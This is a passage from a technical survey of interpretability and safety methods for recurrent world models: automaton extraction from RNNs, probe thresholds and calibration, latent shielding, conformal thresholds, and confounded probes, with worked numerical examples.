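All these methods fix the number of bins or clusters, or at least the size of the code, in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead starts with a single cell and splits it only when the network's behaviour requires it.

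Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given sequence, which can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all sequences, which is probably intractable to check exactly. The researchers instead compare the proposed automaton with a second one, built from the current cells. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* uses the sequence as a counterexample to revise it. If the second automaton was wrong, two hidden states that lead to different answers must share a cell, and a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, separates them. After a larger first split, each refinement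 adds exactly one cell.

Within a limit of 30 seconds, the method usually extracted 10- or 11-state automata from networks trained to imitate random 10-state automata, and these agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of test sequences. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues also divided each unit's range into two halves, which gives 2⁵⁰ possible cells even for their smallest networks. These automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

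The counterexamples are also useful for finding errors that a test set misses. An LSTM that recognised simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, but the search soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". K-means with up to 100 clusters produced an automaton that rejected everything. The query method has trouble with such networks too, because when a network has learned something irregular, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out.

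### When the cells match the network's own structure

Any set of vectors can be divided into cells, so extracting an automaton from a network doesn't show that the network works like one. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) provides better evidence by extracting automata throughout training. The network had to report whether it had received an odd or even number of 1s, the same task as in the push-button light example. Two hidden states counted as the same if they were within a small distance ε of each other.

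The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which means that the network had memorised them. Once the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. When few enough remained to form a finite automaton, the network, which had trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols, suddenly became accurate on every length tested, including 10,000 symbols. Because the merging coincided with this change in behaviour far outside the training data, the cells are probably not an artefact of ε. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged also matched on every possible future output. The states merged only when the network had enough training data and small initial weights. Otherwise, it fitted its training sequences but never formed a finite automaton.

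Another test is to disturb the hidden state and see whether it returns to its cell. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise to the units during training. This drove the active units towards −1 or 1, where the hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat and dampens the noise. For one of the Tomita grammars, only 4 of the 20 units were active, and the hidden states formed eight tight clusters, which reduced to the correct five-state automaton. After a random disturbance, the hidden state returned to the expected sequence of clusters within a few steps. A cut-off at zero is clearly meaningful for the four active units, since almost none of their activations lie near it. The other 16 units stay close to zero and can be left out of the code. In a comparable network trained without noise, a typical unit's activations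 spread over the whole range, so any cut-off would separate nearly identical hidden states.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extract automata from recurrent controllers in a favourable case. They trained simplified controllers, with no nonlinear activations, to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid. They clustered hidden states within a distance ε of each other and halved ε whenever the transitions conflicted. The extracted automata provably add and multiply numbers of any length. Extending this guarantee to the original controller requires assuming that no further run would change the extracted automaton. In one example, the automaton stopped changing after 23 runs. Testing alone can't establish that the automaton and controller agree on all inputs, because Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can determine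 how long the test inputs must be to guarantee agreement on all longer ones.

However, a network can produce discrete behaviour without storing discrete states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output of processes that jump at random between a few states. The networks matched the statistics of the output but had no separate resting point for each state. Without input noise, the hidden state always settled at the same point. With noise, it moved around closed loops, slowing down in some regions and moving quickly between them. For processes whose states form a chain, the number of slow regions did not increase as the number of states rose from two to five. Clustering would probably find the slow regions, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the states of the original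 process.

Van Rossem and Saxe warn that an automaton may describe a network incompletely when the data are complex or continuous. Position and speed are continuous, so there is little reason to expect clear gaps between the hidden states that encode them.

### Naming the cells

Even a well-chosen cell is identified only by a number, so finding out what it means requires comparing the time steps that fall into it with recorded labels. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* for a small recurrent network that predicted sequences of letters. They clustered each unit's activations separately, wrote every hidden state as a string of cluster numbers, and built a table matching strings to letters. The table decoded the letters in the test data perfectly.

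Naming cells therefore also requires labels, and it may still fail. If the door is open in 60% of the steps in cell 7, neither "open" nor "closed" is a good name, and collecting more labels won't help because the cell's boundary is in the wrong place. A supervised probe instead uses the labels to place the boundary.

### Putting a threshold on a probe

For a yes-or-no variable, a linear probe computes a margin m = w·h + b and assigns the positive label when m > 0. For a logistic probe, a cut-off τ on the probability is the same as a cut-off of log(τ/(1 − τ)) on the margin, so τ = 0.5 gives the rule m > 0. For a continuous variable, the threshold is in the variable's own units, such as 0.5 metres per second.

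A small error in the reading can change the label when the true value is close to the limit. Suppose a speed probe's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. At a true speed of 0.45, the reading exceeds the limit of 0.5 when the error is more than 0.05, which happens about 31% of the time. The table shows how often the label is positive at several speeds, with the cut-off at the limit and with a more cautious cut-off of 0.4.

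| True speed (m/s) | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.45 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.55 | 69% | 93% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 99.9% |

Lowering the cut-off reduces the misses at 0.55 metres per second from 31% to 7%, but the alarm is then on more than half the time at 0.45, which is within the limit. Only a more accurate probe can reduce both misses and false alarms.

#### Calibration

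A probability cut-off means what it appears to mean only if the probe is calibrated. Among all the steps where a calibrated probe outputs 0.8, the label is positive in 80%:

P(y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

To check whether a probe's outputs are calibrated, one can sort held-out steps into groups by output and compare each group's average output with its share of positive labels. Probes with many weights and few labels tend to be poorly calibrated. If some weighted sum separates the training examples perfectly, an unpenalised logistic fit can always reduce its loss by making the weights larger, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling, a common correction, fits two numbers a and c on held-out episodes and replaces the margin m with a·m + c.

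Weighting the classes equally during training helps a probe learn rare events but makes its outputs poorly calibrated. If 1% of steps are positive, equal weighting multiplies the predicted odds of a positive by 99. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of about 1%, and an output of 0.9 to about 8%.

Regression probes need the same check. The over-penalised velocity probe described earlier reads 0.013 metres per second when the true velocity is 0.3. Its output would not reach a limit of 0.5 until the agent was moving at almost 12 metres per second. But its output is perfectly correlated with velocity, so a cut-off of about 0.022 would give perfect labels.

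#### Misses and false alarms

Once the probabilities are calibrated, the costs of the two errors determine the cut-off. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a positive step and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, that is, when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the probability cut-off for a calibrated probe is 1/21, or about 5%. With an uncalibrated probe, one can try many cut-offs on labelled held-out episodes and choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of misses and false alarms.

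Wu and colleagues choose a cut-off from error rates alone. For larger networks such as language models, they average the activations that accompany a known pattern and count a new activation vector as a match if it is close enough to that average. The maximum distance allowed is that of the farthest training example of the pattern, so a single outlier can make the detector much less strict. They try 40 settings for selecting the units to compare, looking for a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate. The number of false alarms also depends on how common the pattern is, which these two rates don't take into account.

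Suppose 1% of steps are positive, and the thresholded probe correctly labels 95% of positive steps (its sensitivity) and 95% of negative steps (its specificity). In 10,000 steps, it finds 95 of the 100 positives but also labels 495 of the 9,900 negatives as positive. Only 95 of its 590 positive labels, or about 16%, are correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% at the same sensitivity would leave about 10 false positives and make roughly 91% of positive labels correct, so for rare events it is usually worth improving specificity first.

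A detector whose alarms are right 16% of the time may still be worth having. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the 95 correct alarms prevent far more harm than the 495 false ones cause, as long as the operator doesn't start ignoring the alarms.

#### Flicker

When the true value stays near the cut-off, the label can switch back and forth often. If the true speed is a steady 0.5 metres per second, with independent errors and ten readings a second, a single cut-off changes the label about five times a second. Hysteresis reduces this by using two cut-offs. If the alarm turns on above 0.6 and turns off only below 0.4, the label changes about 1.6 times a second in the same conditions. Between the two cut-offs, the label depends on its previous value, so the same hidden state can have either label.

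The alarm can also require a minimum duration, such as three readings in a row above the limit. At a true speed of 0.45, three given readings all exceed 0.5 only 3% of the time if their errors are independent. This requirement delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds and makes it miss any event that lasts only one or two steps. In a recurrent network, the errors are unlikely to be independent because each hidden state is computed from the one before. If an error typically lasts for a second, three readings in a row are hardly better evidence than one.

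### What the label leaves out

A label doesn't record how far the value is from the boundary. Speeds of 0.51 and 1.5 metres per second get the same label, while 0.49 and 0.51 get different ones. A controller that receives only the label therefore can't slow down gradually as it approaches the limit.

A discrete label leaves out uncertainty. Suppose the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second, the probe reads 0.45 on two occasions, and the true speed is normally distributed around the reading. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance that the agent is over the limit is below 1%. If it is 0.3, perhaps because fog obscures the camera's view, the chance is 43%. Both readings get the same label because both are below the limit. It makes sense to store the continuous reading and an estimate of its error with the label.

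#### A new controller

A cut-off that works well under one controller can fail under another, even if the probe is just as accurate. Suppose the probe's speed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the cut-off is the speed limit of 0.5. If the first controller drives at either 0.2 or 0.8, both speeds are three standard deviations from the limit, so the label is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If a new controller is tuned to stay just within the limit and drives at 0.45, the false-alarm rate rises to 31%.

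A probability cut-off can fail when the share of positive steps changes. For example, a logistic probe might be calibrated on random pushes, where 20% of steps are over the limit, and then applied to a careful controller that exceeds the limit on 1% of steps. If the distribution of hidden states within each class stays the same, an output of 0.5 now corresponds to a probability of about 4%. That distribution often changes too, because a new controller takes the network into situations that were rare in the probe's training data. The probe may then need refitting as well as a new cut-off.

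Anyone who changes the controller should therefore record new labelled episodes under it and check both the calibration and the cut-off. Conformal thresholds, which aim to keep the rate of misses below a chosen level, also depend on calibration data that resemble the conditions of use. Without new labels, an operator can still monitor how often the label is positive. A sudden change means the agent's behaviour or the probe's accuracy has changed, but the operator needs labelled data to tell which.

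## Using thresholded labels to enforce safety rules

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller proposes, lets the safe ones through, and replaces the others with an action from a backup controller. To do this, it has to label a situation as safe or unsafe before it happens. A recurrent world model can help by predicting the latent states that an action would lead to. A classifier trained on labelled examples then gives each state a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. The classifier is a supervised probe, but its errors matter more here because a wrong label can cause an accident or stop the robot unnecessarily.

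### Latent shielding

Researchers in formal verification call this kind of filter a shield. A classical shield tests actions against a hand-built model of the environment and can guarantee that the agent never breaks a given rule. Few realistic environments come with such a model. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the hand-built model with the RSSM of a Dreamer agent and calls the method latent shielding.

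The first step is to turn the rule into labels. He and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One test environment is a grid with some red squares, which the agent must not enter before the episode ends. After every step, a program checks the rule against the true state and records whether the agent has broken it.

A violation head learns to predict these labels from the latent state (h_t, z_t). Its error is part of the RSSM's training loss, so the head is a jointly trained probe. Violations get three times the weight of safe steps.

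When the agent proposes an action, the RSSM simulates N futures of H steps each. Each starts from the current latent state and the proposed action, then continues with actions from the agent's policy plus a little noise. The futures differ because the RSSM draws z at random.

The shield then counts the futures in which the head labels at least one state unsafe. If v_n is 1 for such a future and 0 otherwise, the shield overrides the action when

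(1/N) Σ_n v_n > ε

With 20 imagined futures and ε = 0.15, the shield overrides an action only if at least four of those futures violate the safety rule. It then tries other actions until it finds one with a safe imagined future, and picks an action at random if there is none.

One unsafe label marks a whole future as unsafe, so a small error rate per state becomes a larger one per future. If the head wrongly labels 3% of safe states as unsafe, independently at each step, a safe future of six steps has a 17% chance of containing a false alarm. With ten futures and ε = 0.15, the shield would override about half of all safe actions.

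An untrained head may label everything unsafe. The shield then stops the agent from exploring, so the head never gets the data that would correct it. He and colleagues therefore switch the shield on gradually. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes and fully on only after 30. Agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

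In test episodes of 500 steps on a fixed grid, the shielded agent broke the rule 0.30 times on average, compared with 2.25 times for an unshielded Dreamer agent. On grids that changed every episode, the averages were 4.5 and 33.7. A shield with access to the simulator's program allowed no violations in either setting. Some of the improvement may not come from the overrides, because the shielded agent also received a penalty instead of its reward whenever it broke the rule or the shield overrode its action.

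The shield was less useful in a task where a car must stop at the edge of a cliff and its controls sometimes stick. When the controls stuck 10% of the time, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent fell in testing, and the shielded agent earned less reward (8.6 versus 10.8). When they stuck half the time, the shield reduced falls from 0.54 to 0.18 per episode.

Latent shielding lacks the safety guarantee of classical shielding because its imagined futures are only as accurate as the RSSM. The agent also has to break the rule during training to learn what a violation looks like. However, an engineer can decode the imagined futures behind an override to see what triggered it.

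Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many futures such a shield needs. To estimate the share of safe futures to within η with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

m ≥ (1/(2η²)) ln(2/δ)

futures from the true dynamics. With a learned model, the bound is four times as large, and the model's one-step predictions must also be within η/n of the truth, where n is the number of steps. This distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

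Their own shield, built on DreamerV3, uses 512 futures, η = 0.09 and a look-ahead of 30 steps. By the learned-model bound, 512 futures give the stated accuracy with a probability of only about 75%, and only if each one-step prediction is within 0.003 of the truth. DreamerV3's training loss favors smaller prediction errors, but nothing shows that they get that small. The shield still led to fewer violations during training than plain DreamerV3 in all five Atari games. At the extremes, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in one game and from 167,933 to 132,147 in another. Each result comes from a single training run.

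### Failures that are already unavoidable

A shield that checks only the next H steps misses a violation that is further away but already unavoidable. Suppose a car drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. Half a metre from a wall, its label is still "safe" because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. At ten steps a second, the crash is three steps away, so a shield with H = 2 doesn't detect it.

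Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, address this with latent safety filters. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) on the world model's latent state z, with positive scores for safe states and negative ones for failures. The loss is

ReLU(δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe example, ReLU(δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure

so it reaches zero only when every score lies at least δ on the correct side of zero. They then use reinforcement learning inside imagined rollouts to learn a safety value,

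V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent state after action a. Roughly, V(z) is the worst score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. In the car example, ℓ is positive half a metre from the wall but V is negative. The filter overrides an action when the value of the predicted next state falls to a small threshold or below, and substitutes the action with the highest value.

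The classifier makes it possible to enforce rules that are hard to write as a formula, such as not spilling sweets from an open bag, because it learns from images of spills that people have labeled. Nakamura and colleagues used the method with an RSSM for a simulated car and with a non-recurrent model for a robot arm. They note, however, that the robot can only try to avoid failure as its world model represents it.

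### Wax that looks the same at any temperature

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when a world model's latent representation leaves out the quantity a safety rule depends on. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax from overheating, which they defined as an average temperature above 72°C. The controller left the pan on the heat, so only the safety filter could prevent overheating.

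They trained a Dreamer world model on 180 recordings in which a person used the arm to lift the pan. They labelled a step unsafe when the wax's average brightness in an infrared image, which rises with temperature, exceeded 0.75, corresponding to 72°C. One version of the model received only colour images, and another received both colour and infrared. Each version had its own classifier and safety filter.

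In 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan in time every time. The colour-only filter failed in 85% of trials.

#### Measuring what the images reveal

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap: the observations don't reveal whether the robot is violating the rule now. Wax changes its appearance when it melts, but colour images give only a rough idea of its temperature. To measure the gap, they estimated the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

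I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The second term is hard to compute directly, so they trained a linear probe to predict the label and calibrated its probabilities. The probe's average negative log-probability of the true label, its cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Y | X). Therefore

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

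Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the available information about the label that the probe recovers.

The colour-image probe was 87% accurate but recovered only 22% of this information. With infrared images, the figures were 97% and 80%. The accuracy looks good mainly because most steps are safe. About 90% of the outcomes were also safe in the recordings that Kim and colleagues used to test the world models' predictions. The colour probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and on unsafe examples, was also low at 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

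The 22% is a lower bound, because a stronger probe might recover more. The test set was also small, with only a tenth of the wax probes' 40 recordings. More importantly for a recurrent model, the probe read the encoder's output for an image rather than h_t. A recurrent network could in principle estimate the temperature from how long the pan has been on the heat. The trials suggest that this network didn't estimate it well enough, but that can't be confirmed from the probe's score.

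#### Knowing when to act and knowing what to do

The colour-only filter usually intervened early, at an average brightness of 0.59, below the limit of 0.75. It failed because its backup controller then left the pan on the hotplate.

The model's predictions help explain why. Kim and colleagues gave each model three steps of history, had it predict the next 16, and compared the predicted labels with the real ones. From their figures, only 36% of the colour-only model's overheating predictions were correct, compared with 95% for the model with infrared. In one example, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating, and a backup controller trained inside such a model has little incentive to lift it.

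A filter can also go wrong when its images don't show a failure as it happens. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle sits on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats, but in colour images the vehicle looks burnt only after it has left. The filter trained on colour images learned to stay on the disc, where no failure is visible, while the one trained on infrared images learned to drive off in time.

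#### Infrared during training only

The solution for the wax task kept colour images as the only input but trained the latent state to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. This resembles joint training with a probe whose label is a whole infrared image. The robot doesn't need an infrared camera after training. The table compares the three models, and its F1 column gives the F1 score for the prediction "safe" over the 16 imagined steps.

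| World model | Label information in the input | F1 for "safe" | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 22% | 0.90 | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 85% | 0.99 | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour input, both reconstructed | 15% | 0.94 | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The extra training couldn't add information to a colour image, and the probe's score stayed low. But the model learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, which was enough for the backup controller to act correctly in every trial. The filter still couldn't determine the wax's temperature, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

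### Conformal thresholds

A prediction gap is a different problem, in which the robot can see a failure after it happens but can't predict it. Kim and colleagues studied this with a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. Spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. Their world model is a vision transformer that takes the last three time steps as input, not a recurrent network, so the results show how the problem arises in world models generally but not how an RSSM would handle it.

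A probe on the colour images recovered 96% of the information about whether rice had already spilled. Predicting a spill was much harder, because the camera can't see inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the motions that caused a spill. A model that also used readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

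The filter accepts a motion if the highest failure probability in the imagined rollout is below a cut-off. If a model's probabilities are too low, one can lower the cut-off to compensate. One usually chooses the cut-off by weighing misses against false alarms on held-out data. A conformal threshold instead guarantees a miss rate chosen in advance.

Suppose we have 99 held-out hazards, meaning actions that led to a failure, and want the filter to accept at most 5% of new ones. We score all 99 with the classifier, where a higher score means more danger, and sort them. The general rule is to take the k-th smallest score, with

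k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

where n is the number of hazards, δ is the target and the brackets mean rounding down. Here k = ⌊0.05 × 100⌋ = 5. If the five smallest scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the cut-off is 0.22, and the filter refuses every action that scores 0.22 or more.

This works because a new hazard, if nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. The filter misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the original 99, which puts it in one of the five lowest places. The chance of that is 5 in 100. This bound on misses holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but a poor classifier usually makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

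The rule needs at least 19 hazards for a 5% target, because k would be zero with fewer. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 hazards, the true miss rate will typically be between 3% and 7%.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used 50 spills and a target of 12%, which makes the cut-off the sixth-smallest score. This was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. The conformal cut-off made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other, but also made it refuse most harmless motions.

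#### When the guarantee holds

The ranking argument requires the calibration hazards and the new hazard to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable if the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. Successive time steps of one episode aren't, and neither are hazards from an old controller followed by hazards from a new one.

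Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) avoid the problem with time steps by calibrating on whole trajectories in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They address unfamiliar situations, where a world model can make nonsensical predictions. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Their filter treats a transition as a failure if the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ too much. To set the limit, they take from each calibration trajectory the level of disagreement that only a small share of its steps exceed, and apply the conformal rule to these levels.

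On a simulated task where a robot pulls a block out of a stack, this reduced failures from 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter to 20%, while the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it fails to detect an unfamiliar one.

Disagreement can also stay low when the model is wrong, as Berger and colleagues showed with drifting RSSM rollouts. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Their filter, which also uses DreamerV3, instead measures prediction error as the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it computes after receiving the next image. The filter then acts on the lowest safety value it finds within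 a radius of the next prediction. If the latest error exceeds the radius, the method aims for a larger radius at the next step; otherwise, it aims for a smaller one. In the slippery zone, their filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit under the other filters they tested.

This step-by-step adjustment, called adaptive conformal inference, keeps the long-run share of prediction errors that exceed the radius near a target, even when the data aren't exchangeable. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, but their guarantee for the capped version assumes exchangeable trajectories. Both guarantees cover errors in predicting the latent state, so they limit accidents only to the extent that the latent state contains what matters for safety.

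### States that share a latent value

An encoder can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent value. The classifier then gives any proposed action the same score in both states, so every threshold either allows the action in both or blocks it in both. In a recurrent model, the latent state also depends on past inputs, so this happens only if those inputs never distinguished the two situations or the network has since lost the information that did.

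Observing the latent state for longer may not help a monitor distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system whose state consists of two numbers. The encoder keeps only the first. The second grows by itself, makes the system less safe as it grows, and never influences the first. If this hidden number starts at zero in one run and slightly above zero in another, the run that starts at zero stays safe while the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The latent values and actions are identical throughout, so a monitor that reads only these cannot tell the runs apart. Checking for prediction errors doesn't help either, because the world model predicts its own latent values perfectly. If the hidden number shrank by itself instead, a fixed safety margin could be enough.

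Training doesn't necessarily prevent such losses of information. Some world models learn to predict their own next latent vector rather than the next image. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that, for some systems, such a model can reach its lowest possible training loss while discarding every unstable direction of motion, the kind in which deviations grow unless a controller corrects them. They add a second task, in which the network must work out the robot's actions from the first and last latent vectors of a sequence. They prove that, for linear systems, if the network does this perfectly, the encoder keeps everything the actions can affect over the length of the sequence.

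#### Overlap

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify the problem of shared latent values in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The latent vectors are continuous, so two recorded steps almost never have exactly the same one. They therefore group similar latent vectors with k-means, group similar actions too, and call each pairing of a latent group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

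Suppose a dataset has 100 safe transitions, with 40 in a cell without hazards, 50 in a cell with one hazard and 10 in a cell with nine. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 transitions are in cells that contain hazards.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards. The proof is short. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, and with it all the safe transitions there. It therefore refuses at least

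Σ_{j: b_j ≥ 1} a_j / Σ_j a_j

of the safe transitions, which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The overlap depends on cell size, so it is only useful for comparing latents at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so a real filter may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

#### Three places to put the safety labels

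Mootz and colleagues used overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block is visible in the camera images but not included in the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. A hazard is any action that makes the ball hit the block or a wall, immediately or while it brakes afterwards.

The world model is the non-recurrent model from Toso and colleagues. Its encoder, a vision transformer, receives two consecutive images, their difference, and the ball's position and velocity. The first design applies a classifier to this model's latent vector, which the planner also uses. The second adds a label-prediction term to the world model's training loss, as He and colleagues did with their RSSM. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels.

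Separate training avoids a problem that *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes for another non-recurrent world model. Fine-tuning the model's image encoder while training the safety filter greatly improved collision avoidance, but the model's learned dynamics no longer fit the changed latent vectors.

For each design, Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier and set a conformal threshold with a target of 2%. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The last row of the table comes from running the planner with each filter.

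| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent retained almost no information about the block, although the block was in the images. The action-recovery task probably didn't help here because no action can move the block. All three filters met the 2% target, but the first still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The conformal bound is an average over all hazards, and most of them involved walls, which a filter can avoid from the ball's position alone. Anyone relying on such a bound should check the miss rate separately for each kind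 of hazard.

Adding the labels to the world model's training made little difference. This may not hold for an RSSM, which is also trained to reconstruct the image and can learn to encode a visible block that way. Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for the label loss and trained that model once.

The refusal rates depend on both whether the information is present and how it is formatted. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it read the simulator's full state, which includes the block's position. It refused fewer when it read the separate safety latent, whose encoder had learned a format in which safe and unsafe actions were easier to separate.

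With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The 2% bound doesn't formally apply to these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner heading for a goal proposes different actions.

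## How a probe comes to read the wrong variable

Changing the controller can make an accurate probe less accurate, and it can also reveal that the probe never read the intended variable. A probe is trained only to match its labels, so if two variables rise and fall together in the training data, it can succeed by reading either one. The unintended variable is called a confound.

### A speed probe that reads position

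In the two-unit network, the hidden state is h_t = (x_t, x_{t-1}), with positions in metres and steps of 0.1 seconds, and the weights (10, −10) give the velocity. Suppose all the training episodes come from a controller that speeds up as the agent leaves its starting point, so that the velocity is always half the position: v_t = 0.5 x_t. Then

x_{t-1} = x_t − 0.1 v_t = 0.95 x_t

and every hidden state is a multiple of (1, 0.95). A probe with weights (w_1, w_2) and no constant outputs (w_1 + 0.95 w_2) x_t. This matches every label if

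w_1 + 0.95 w_2 = 0.5

The correct weights satisfy this equation, since 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. So do the weights (0.5, 0), which use only the current position, and infinitely many others. The labels can't decide between them, so the penalty on large weights does. Ridge regression with a very small λ picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which points along (1, 0.95) itself:

w = 0.5 × (1, 0.95) / (1² + 0.95²) ≈ (0.263, 0.250)

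Its squared weights add up to 0.13, compared with 200 for the correct solution.

This probe fits the training labels perfectly. It also has an R² of 1 on held-out episodes from the same controller, so splitting the data by episode gives no protection. But when the agent stands still at 1 metre, the hidden state is (1, 1) and the probe reads about 0.51 metres per second. Substituting x_{t-1} = x_t − 0.1 v_t shows what it reads in general:

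reading ≈ 0.512 x_t − 0.025 v_t

The reading is about half the position, and it even falls slightly as the agent speeds up.

Data from a second policy can reveal the error. If random pushes make position and velocity independent, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 metre and 0.3 metres per second, the probe's R² drops to about −3, while the correct weights still give an R² of 1. Adding such data to the training set also corrects the fit. A single step at rest at 1 metre adds the equation w_1 + w_2 = 0, and only (10, −10) satisfies both equations. With a larger penalty, however, a few such steps have little effect. With λ = 10 and a large dataset from the first controller, halving the false reading at rest at 1 metre would take about 7,600 of these steps.

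Perfect correlations are rare, but a strong correlation can also make a probe read the wrong variable. Suppose velocity is half the position plus independent variation of 0.1 metres per second, and positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre. With 1,000 steps and λ = 10, ridge regression moves only about 0.5% of the way to the correct weights. The probe still reads position, yet it predicts velocity with an R² of 0.96.

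Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well probes on the image network ResNet-50 can detect objects when trained only on confounds. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected horseless images that the probe had labelled "horse", and trained a new probe to distinguish these from other horseless images. Across all the objects, the new probes detected the objects with 74% accuracy, although their training data contained no examples of them. The ordinary probes had 81% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The two probes for each object also had similar weights, but partly because the ordinary probe's errors supplied the new probe's training data.

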